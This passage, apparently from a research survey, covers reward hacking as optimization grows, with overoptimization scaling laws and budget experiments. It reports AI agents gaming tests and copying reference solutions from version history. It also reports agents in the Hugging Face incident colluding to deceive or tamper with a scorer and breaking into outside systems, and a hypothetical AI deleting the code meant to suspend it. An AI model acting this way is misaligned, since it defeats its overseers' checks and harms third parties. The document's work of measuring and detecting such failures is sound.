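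The ceiling also applies to good ideas. If people would think of a brilliant solution once in a million tries, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will produce it at most once in 10,000 tries. Developers who want such solutions more often have to exceed the tested budget, which weakens the guarantee.

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, even when its KL divergence from the starting policy matches that of a tested best-of-n policy. Beirami and colleagues showed that ln n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had used as the formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, is an upper bound on it. For n = 1,000, the bound is about 5.9 nats. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in a million samples, best-of-1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, but a different policy with a KL divergence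 of 5.9 nats could use it on 48% of tasks. Whether training produces such a policy depends on whether the exploit comes up during training and how strongly the reward reinforces it.

### Models that understand what people meant

More capable models should also be better at understanding what people intend. A language model that has read a lot about software knows that a programmer who asks for passing tests wants a working program. Yudkowsky answers that a system can understand an intention without pursuing it. Edge instantiation assumes the *orthogonality thesis*, roughly the claim that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. On this view, an AI will act on what people meant only if its builders give it that goal. In a small example of this, the Tmax agent called its own shortcut cheating and then submitted the key anyway.

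Better understanding helps if an abler model judges the work and marks down a rewritten test that a weaker judge would have passed, because that exploit then stops scoring. It can also help a planning agent that gets its goal in words, since the agent has to interpret the request before acting. But a successful exploit gets full marks from a fixed test suite whatever the model understands, and a model that understands the suite better may find more ways around it. Telling which effect is larger requires comparing models of different ability.

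### The omnipotence test

Designers can't reliably predict what a stronger system will discover or be able to do, so Yudkowsky proposed that safety shouldn't depend on such predictions. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he asks designers to imagine that their AI knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the AI would then do something catastrophic, they should treat this as a bug now. Similarly, if NASA engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket's engines, they would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years.

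If the test requires a perfect objective, probably no real system could pass it. Practically every objective misranks some outputs, as Wang and colleagues argue, and an all-powerful optimizer could search through all of them. But Yudkowsky also counts failing safely as a pass. An AI could pause whenever it gains a capability that its programmers haven't approved, or choose only among kinds of plans that people have already approved. The difficulty then becomes detecting new capabilities, and he says only that this should be possible.

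A commenter on the page, whom another calls Paul, considered a system in which one of many parts becomes omniscient. He thought that safety in this case would be nice to have but "pretty ambitious", and he wasn't convinced that it mattered much, because he didn't expect huge differences in power to go unnoticed. He added that designers can say fairly precisely how small the differences need to be. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or shut down. Paul's position is close to ordinary engineering, where a bridge has to carry its rated load with a margin, not an infinite load. It works for AI to the extent that developers can determine how much optimization the objective will face.

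### The case for testing in steps

Danaher's safety test objection is much stronger if it doesn't rely on a single round of tests before release. Developers could instead increase the optimization budget in small steps, test at each new level before deploying at it, and fix the objective whenever something goes wrong. They then wouldn't have to infer how a very strong optimizer will behave from how a very weak one does.

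Sampling arithmetic suggests that testing with gradually stronger optimizers can reveal an exploit before it becomes common. Suppose an exploit outscores every honest answer and has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw. Best-of-1,000 returns it on 0.1% of tasks, best-of-10,000 on 1%, best-of-100,000 on about 10% and best-of-a-million on 63%. A developer who starts at best-of-1,000, raises the budget tenfold at a time and tests 1,000 tasks at each level has a 63% chance of seeing the exploit at the first level and will almost certainly have seen it by best-of-10,000. Even in Yudkowsky's example, the smile-counting AI tickled people before it discovered heroin, and careful programmers could have taken the tickling as a warning about the whole objective.

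This defense depends on failures becoming common gradually. They do under sampling, but a new tool or a sudden insight can take an exploit from impossible to routine in a single step. Early failures must also be mild enough to learn from. Even then, a repair can pass weak tests and fail against a stronger optimizer. In one of Yudkowsky's examples on Arbital, programmers install code that suspends the AI when it has a certain kind of bad thought, so that they can edit its goals. The code works throughout development, until a more advanced version of the AI deletes the code after realizing that it can only lower the AI's score.

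Yudkowsky also doubts that developers would keep to their standards if nothing passed. He compares them to someone who tries to get a sorting program by generating random code and discarding whatever doesn't sort. No candidate ever passes, and eventually somebody gets frustrated enough to relax the test. Advocates of testing in steps can answer that this objection is about developers' discipline and would apply to any safety method that sometimes requires them to stop.

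## Do failures appear as systems grow more capable?

Testing an objective in steps works only if its failures appear early enough to act on, which depends on how failure rates change as systems improve. Researchers have found three patterns. *Gated* failures are absent in weak systems and common in strong ones. *Declining* failures become rarer, because stronger systems can do the intended work and gain little from an exploit. In *mixed* cases, the rate rises and then falls across generations, or depends heavily on the task.

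### Small agents with flawed rewards

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed reward functions across four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward with a "true" reward that represented the intended value. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on the flawed reward and scored them on the true one. The largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

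As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of the five, it fell sharply at a particular network size, and the agent's behavior changed visibly at the same point. Pan and colleagues called these sudden changes phase transitions.

In one case, a traffic reward used average speed in place of average commute time. Smaller networks merged the car they controlled onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. But the stopped car stayed stuck, and the average commute got longer. Braking is no harder than merging, so the smaller networks probably had the skill to use this exploit, but training never led them to it.

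Pan and colleagues varied three other capabilities, each in one environment. When they let the traffic agent control acceleration in finer steps, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When they gave the COVID-19 agent better information by testing more of the population, the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, under a reward that penalized jerky flying too little, the true reward rose and then declined with longer training. Larger networks caused no such decline in Riverraid under a reward with the same kind of flaw. An objective can therefore look sound when testers vary one capability and fail when they vary another.

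Four of the nine rewards caused no drop in the true reward as networks grew. One of the four rewarded the agent for staying alive in Riverraid while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

The COVID-19 result also depends on what one accepts as the true reward. The larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see many people getting sick. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would say the larger network governed better.

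This study is good evidence that gated failures exist, since four appeared in simple environments. We can't use it to estimate how common they are in practice, because the researchers chose the flaws themselves and trained small networks from scratch.

### A threshold in language models

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar threshold in language models. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming-contest problems. The objective was the score on an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses, and a complete test suite represented the intended value. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

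With the same training budget, larger Qwen2.5 models hacked more often. By the end of training, the hacking rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the one with 7 billion, and 65% for the one with 14 billion. The largest model improved at the real task at first, and its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100. That rate then fell to 12% as hacking increased, while the model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%.

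The researchers also showed each model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the task, and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and what would explain any mismatch. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave clear answers to all three questions for only 10% of the programs, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger models. The smallest model probably hacked so little because it seldom recognized an exploit, as we would expect if its discovery gate were closed.

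This supports the gated pattern, but with only three model sizes tested, the threshold could be anywhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a longer training run could move it. The threshold was also measured on only one kind of task, with three particular exploits. In the Countdown-Code experiment, cheating didn't follow model size.

### Rates that rose and then fell

Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, looked for the same trend in commercial models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a benchmark task. The runs came from 29 cohorts, each pairing one model with one of five benchmarks.

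A program first scanned each run for warning signs, such as a visit to an outside website. A language model then judged whether the agent had earned the pass, a second model challenged that judgment, and a third decided the case if the two disagreed. The judges confirmed a violation only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific shortcut to affect its grade. They labeled other undeserved passes as unearned.

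To check this procedure, two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs. They agreed on the full label for 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how accurate the judges were on the other eight runs, where the researchers disagreed.

The largest changes occurred on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks from real projects. The first three models below are from Anthropic and the others are from OpenAI.

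| Model | Matched tasks | Confirmed violations | Violation rate | Rate of all unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 4% |

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on matched tasks. For the two earlier models in each group, the matched tasks were those that both had passed. Matching prevents a model from looking worse because it passed a different set of tasks, some of which may be easier to exploit. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt on it was a violation.

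Matching also creates a selection effect. If a model stops cheating on a task it can't solve honestly, it fails the task, which then drops out of the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so the selection effect explains only about 7 points of the 62-point drop. Counting violations against all 70 tasks that each Anthropic model attempted avoids this effect and shows the same pattern. The rates are 31% for Opus 4.7, 56% for Fable 5 and 6% for Fable 5.1.

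Opus 4.7 also had more chances to produce a violation, because it had three tries at each task and Fable 5 had one. With a single try, Opus 4.7's violation rate on the matched tasks would have been between 8% and 24%, depending on how often it cheated more than once on the same task. So the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

The increase for OpenAI's models is smaller if we include unearned passes that the judges didn't confirm as deliberate. GPT-5.1 Codex had 29 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol had only two. The rate of all unearned passes still rose substantially, from 30% to 70%, compared with a rise from 2% to 68% for those confirmed as deliberate. Some of the apparent growth in cheating may therefore come from models revealing more clearly what they were doing.

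The most serious limitation is that the cohorts ran under different configurations. In most violations, the agent found the reference solution in a project's version history, and cohorts differed in whether agents could reach that history or the internet. Across all five benchmarks, violations of this kind fell from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because a change in configuration may have contributed.

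The other four benchmarks account for 45 of the 170 confirmed violations on matched tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's models went from 1 violation in 78 tasks (GPT-5.5) to 10 in 78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) and then none in 68 (GPT-6 Astra). Anthropic's models each had one to three violations in 67 tasks, too few to show a trend. On MCP Atlas, which tests how well agents use external tools, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%.

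These results are mixed, and even the steep rise on SWE-bench Pro may not mean that greater capability made the cheating possible. Opus 4.7 had already copied a solution from version history in one of the cases that Luo and colleagues later repaired, so it could already cheat this way. Fable 5 cheated on 25 matched tasks where Opus 4.7 hadn't, while the reverse was true of only one, but Fable 5 may have looked for shortcuts more often or had easier access to them.

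### Stronger models with smaller gaps

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found a decline. They asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software from written specifications. The projects ranged from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. The researchers then ran a hidden set that combined the same features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification should pass both sets.

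The researchers measured reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Nearly all models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but the gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. No model closed the gap completely, and more search didn't reliably remove it.

A gap of this kind can arise without any intention to cheat. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorized test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. Other agents wrote features that worked separately but failed together, and many of those may have been honest attempts by models that couldn't design a large program. We should expect only the honest failures to fade as programming skill improves. The smaller gaps of stronger models are therefore stronger evidence that honest failures decline than that deliberate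 exploits do.

The decline may also disappear when developers give stronger models larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs shorter than 10,000 lines and 100 points on those longer than 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a longer task wasn't always harder.

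These findings are compatible with the threshold Beigi and colleagues reported. They trained models on a flawed reward that reinforced any exploit the models found, and only models able to recognize an exploit learned to use it regularly. The SpecBench agents used already-trained models that had a full specification to follow. A more capable model can therefore be more likely both to learn an exploit during training and to write good software when asked.

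### What a failure rate combines

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to infer any general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates, because comparisons between models don't separate size from training, prompting, architecture or the choice of tasks. Their comparison of two related DeepSeek models suggests that post-training alone may matter a great deal.

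The rate at which a system exploits an objective can be written as a product of three shares:

rate = opportunity × ability × propensity

Opportunity is the share of tasks where the system's surroundings permit an exploit. Ability is the share of those tasks in which the system could find and carry out the exploit if it tried. Propensity is how often it does so when it has both opportunity and ability. If each is 90%, the system carries out an exploit in 73% of tasks, which happens to be Fable 5's rate on SWE-bench Pro. If any one of the three fell to about 14% and the others stayed at 90%, the rate would drop to Fable 5.1's 11%.

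The meaning of the drop depends on which of the three changed. If the evaluators removed the solutions from the version history, opportunity fell and the objective improved. If Anthropic trained the model not to use them, propensity fell but the flaw remains for the next system. A loss of ability is the least likely explanation, since a newer coding model should be at least as good at reading a project's history.

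Beigi and colleagues showed that a model's propensity to hack can fall while its ability to hack remains. When their 14-billion-parameter model was hacking about 40% of the time, they switched the reward to the complete tests, and the hack rate fell to 3%. But when they asked the model about the fixed set of flawed programs, it still gave clear answers to all three questions about 73% of the time. After 80 steps they restored the incomplete tests, and within 22 steps the model was hacking 25% of the time again, a rate that had originally taken 164 steps to reach. Testers who measured only the hack rate just before the incomplete tests were restored would have found almost nothing wrong.

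Llama 3 8B Instruct, another model in the same study, had the highest recognition score of the models compared, at 82%, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models of similar size. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

Ulurmak and Kurban list what a report on reward hacking should state so that readers can interpret the rate: what counts as one case, whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided that something was an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. Luo and colleagues give most of this information, so readers can see how much the opportunities for reward hacking varied.

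### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices to investigate.

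According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to isolate from one another. Some of their tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break into the software. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository, and turned part of it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

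Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without carrying out the intended attack. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts too and reject such flags, so they began large joint projects to deceive the scorer or tamper with it. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work and was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, and the flags would have received full marks.

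Attack success rates count only exploits that earn reward, so they could miss agents that have a working exploit but spend days looking for one they consider safer.

METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and lacked a small part of the relevant communication. Still, their main conclusions rest on extensive direct evidence, including about 1,300 agent transcripts that include reasoning.

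Weaker agents could probably have revealed part of the problem in advance. An impossible task gives any agent a reason to cheat, since honest work earns nothing, and even the nine-billion-parameter Tmax agent tried to get around a task it was supposed to solve. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the company's technical report, the behavior that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several signs of its models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and didn't act on them. Testing in steps can produce such warnings, but they help only if developers act on them.

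The later stages required more capability. An agent without advanced security skills could not have helped break into another company's systems, however hard it tried to pass. The number of agents also mattered. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test with one agent, or with many agents that had no shared repository, would not have shown this even if each agent had been just as skilled.

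Model size doesn't seem to have been decisive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. METR calls it a "highly-persistent" model. If persistence made the difference, a surrogate of the same size that gave up sooner might have passed the test.

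In this incident, the search for a way to cheat was visible early, but the break-in probably depended on skill, numbers and access that a smaller test would have lacked. Because this was an accident and not a controlled experiment, it can't show on its own how much each factor contributed.

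## Measuring failure as a function of optimization budget

Unlike comparisons between model generations, a budget experiment can isolate the effect of harder optimization because it changes only the budget. Researchers fix the objective, the starting policy and the tasks, then apply more and more optimization. At each level they record the average score on the objective, U, and an independent measure of the intended value, V. U nearly always rises, because the optimizer selects for it. Plotting U and V against the budget shows whether V also rises, and at what budget the two diverge.

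### A gold model in place of people

Measuring V is expensive because people would have to compare a great many outputs at every budget. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which set the standard design, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score is U, and the gold score stands for V.

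*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the same setup. It explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

The policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters that answered a broad range of written instructions. Gao and colleagues optimized it in some experiments with best-of-n and in others with reinforcement learning. Under both, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score, R:

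- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The researchers fitted a and b to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a is how fast the gold score improves at first, and b is how quickly that improvement diminishes. They attribute b mostly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization produces outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

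Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so they think it is probably wrong near that point.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and a and b changed smoothly with proxy size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than a smaller policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable policy always exploits an objective more, but it comes from only two policy sizes.

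The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the right answer, so it was an imperfect measure of what people want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that its design can't capture any mismatch between the gold labels and human intent.

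### Where the curves turn

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gain is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is a − b − b·ln d, so the gain peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, where it equals b·d. It falls to zero at ln d = a/b, where the distance is about 2.7 times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

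The table shows the best-of-n curve for the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, with KL taken as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |

At best-of-100, the gain is 94% of its maximum and still rising, so a tester who stops there sees a healthy result. The gain peaks near n = 1,400 and then declines slowly, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Someone who tested at best-of-100 and deployed at best-of-a-million would lose about 14% of the gain they measured. The gain would disappear entirely only near n = 200 billion.

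Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, also invented, its curve peaks at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148. The coefficients don't carry over between methods, since a = 1 and b = 0.2 would put the reinforcement learning peak at almost 3,000 nats.

Both curves describe a fixed proxy, but developers often collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated that if each of k stages covered an equal distance and followed the same curve from its own start, the gain would become d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k). The peak would then be k times further out. They didn't test this formula, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short.

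### Why KL is a poor common currency

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL from the starting policy than best-of-n did to raise the gold score, and far more to lower it. Best-of-n stays near the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last, and its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They concluded that KL gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

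Such a comparison can go badly wrong for rare exploits. Best-of-1,000 returns a one-in-a-million exploit at most 0.1% of the time, at a cost of about 5.9 nats. A policy that uses the same exploit half the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the starting policy has a KL divergence of

½ ln(0.5/0.000001) + ½ ln(0.5) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats.

The two policies are 0.3 nats apart on the budget axis, yet the second uses the exploit at least 500 times as often.

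KL can also grow without any change in quality. If a policy opens every response with a greeting that the starting policy used once in 400 responses, that alone puts it about 6 nats from the starting policy, and its answers may be no better or worse.

The usual formula for best-of-n, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, can also greatly overstate the KL divergence. If a question has only two possible answers and the starting policy gives each with probability 1/2, best-of-1,000 almost always returns the one with the higher score. The true divergence is ln 2, or 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds it in the other direction, averaging over the starting policy's outputs. That bound is n − 1 − ln n, or about 992 nats for n = 1,000, because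 best-of-1,000 almost never returns the ordinary outputs that the starting policy usually gives.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily make training to a given KL divergence safer. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty made the gold score level off earlier, as early stopping would have, but didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

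Different optimizers can produce different curves from the same faulty objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) demonstrates this in a model with few enough possible outputs to calculate the results exactly. The true reward starts at 0.31. Selection among samples raises it to about 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as the optimizer settles on a rare, bad output that the proxy overrates. A restricted optimizer, which imitates rewriting a prompt, can't concentrate on that output, and the true reward ends at 0.60. But when the proxy overrates a bad output that the restricted optimizer can concentrate on, the true reward ends at 0.04.

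### Smooth decline and sudden exploits

Smooth overoptimization gives some warning. In the worked example, going from best-of-10 to best-of-100 adds only half as much gold score per unit of d as going from one sample to ten, so a tester can see the curve bending well before it peaks.

Tests with weaker optimizers may not detect a discrete exploit. Suppose the same objective also has a one-in-a-million exploit that outscores every honest answer and has a gold score of −10. It lowers the average gold score by 0.001 at best-of-100 and by 0.01 at best-of-1,000. A test on 1,000 tasks would have a sampling error of about 0.03 if gold scores had a standard deviation of 1, so it couldn't detect either change. At best-of-a-million, the exploit appears on 63% of tasks and the average gain falls from about 1 to −6.

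A similar jump occurs in an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(sU) and rescales the total to 1, where U is the output's score and s grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose an exploit scores one point more than every other output and starts with a probability of one in a million. The policy looks clean until about s = 9.2, where the exploit reaches 1% of outputs. Its share then rises to 50% at s = 13.8 and 99% at s = 18.4.

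Actual training is less regular than this. *SimHack* (2026) measures the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs use an exploit. For a discrete failure, this is more informative than an average score. In the paper's coding experiments, the same starting policy developed very differently under different training settings, and a higher initial rate of hacking didn't always lead to an earlier onset.

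The rate of cheating can even fall before it rises. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes two small language models trained on programming problems whose tests they could rewrite. For about 10 training steps they tried to cheat and failed. They then went back to honest attempts until about step 25, when they found a different way of rewriting the tests that worked. Someone who stopped training at step 20 would have seen cheating disappear. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

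### Later curves with learned judges

Researchers have since extended the gold-model design to other methods and larger models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found a similar rise and fall.

The 2022 experiments didn't establish how the useful optimization budget depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. Ignoring constants, the largest possible gain in the paper's theory is the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget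 exceeds that logarithm, extra optimization can't help and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues' data fit this form well, but they fit a plain logarithm about equally well. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm did slightly better. The result is good evidence that the benefit of extra data grows slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The experiments reselected or reweighted outputs from a fixed policy, so we don't yet know whether the law holds when training changes the policy.

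Developers who choose the most accurate reward model without measuring the budget curve can end up with a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave an immediate verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing policies, the judges without reasoning produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

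One policy trained against a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained against the same judge model without its special training had a rating of 542. Comparing only the last step would have favored the untrained judge, even though the trained one gave the higher peak. The gold ratings are also uncertain. The gold judge matched Reddit users' votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody established how well it judges stories that a policy has optimized. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

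*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true value can change as n grows in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The paper also states a theorem that allows at most one change of direction, but a simple case contradicts it. If the proxy ranks ordinary answers lowest, followed by good answers, a rare exploit and then a far rarer brilliant answer, true value rises, falls and rises again as n grows. A single downturn or recovery therefore doesn't show what will happen at larger budgets.

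### Curves for verifiable rewards

A gold model is itself a learned judge, but researchers can avoid this weakness on some tasks by computing the intended value exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a task, built from access-control rules that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A model had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. The rules cover only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can determine which features mattered in each one.

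The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several faulty verifiers. One of these checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant extra features. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its score from the verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to an average of 0.871, so most of the gap between the two final true scores came from missed improvement, and the rest from the decline.

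Other faults produced different curves. A verifier that checked only the words "allow" or "block" gave full marks almost at once, and the model then learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, near where it began. When a language model judged the explanations, the true score stayed level with the score from training with the exact verifier. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment across different models, software and training settings. Training with the faulty verifier gave worse results than training with the exact one in all 10 repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the loss varied and five planned attempts to explain it failed.

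The starting policy also affects the curve. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied simple simulated tasks in which a verifier accepts every correct answer and some exploits. When exploits made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, training improved both acceptance and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Their equations suggest that this is because exploits contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share makes training reinforce them more strongly.

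They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had taught the model the exploit before this training and put a hint for it in every prompt, so the experiment shows how training amplifies a known exploit, not how a model discovers one.

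Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's own records can't reveal such a failure. If the verifier accepts two answers and only one is correct, its records are the same whichever answer is correct. Logging more rewards, probabilities or training updates doesn't solve this, because they all depend on the verifier's verdicts. Checking some answers independently helps. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, correctness on test prompts reached 95.2%.

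### What a good report states

A report on a budget experiment should name the optimizer and give its budget in units that others can reproduce, such as samples per task or training steps. KL divergence also helps compare runs of the same method, if the report says how the researchers calculated it.

Researchers should describe the independent measure in as much detail as the objective, including who or what judged the outputs, how often that judge is wrong, and whether anyone checked the judge's accuracy on heavily optimized outputs. The measure may also need to cover tasks outside the training set. In the Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned on arithmetic puzzles carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

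For reinforcement learning, the number of independent runs matters because an exploit that appears early in one run may never appear in another. Best-of-n has a less obvious version of this problem, because researchers often draw one large pool of answers per prompt and estimate every smaller n from subsets of it. The points on the curve then share samples, and the point for the largest n depends on a single winning answer per prompt, which meant 128 answers in the experiments with n up to 8,192. The report should therefore also give the number of prompts and the number of top-scoring outputs that people read.

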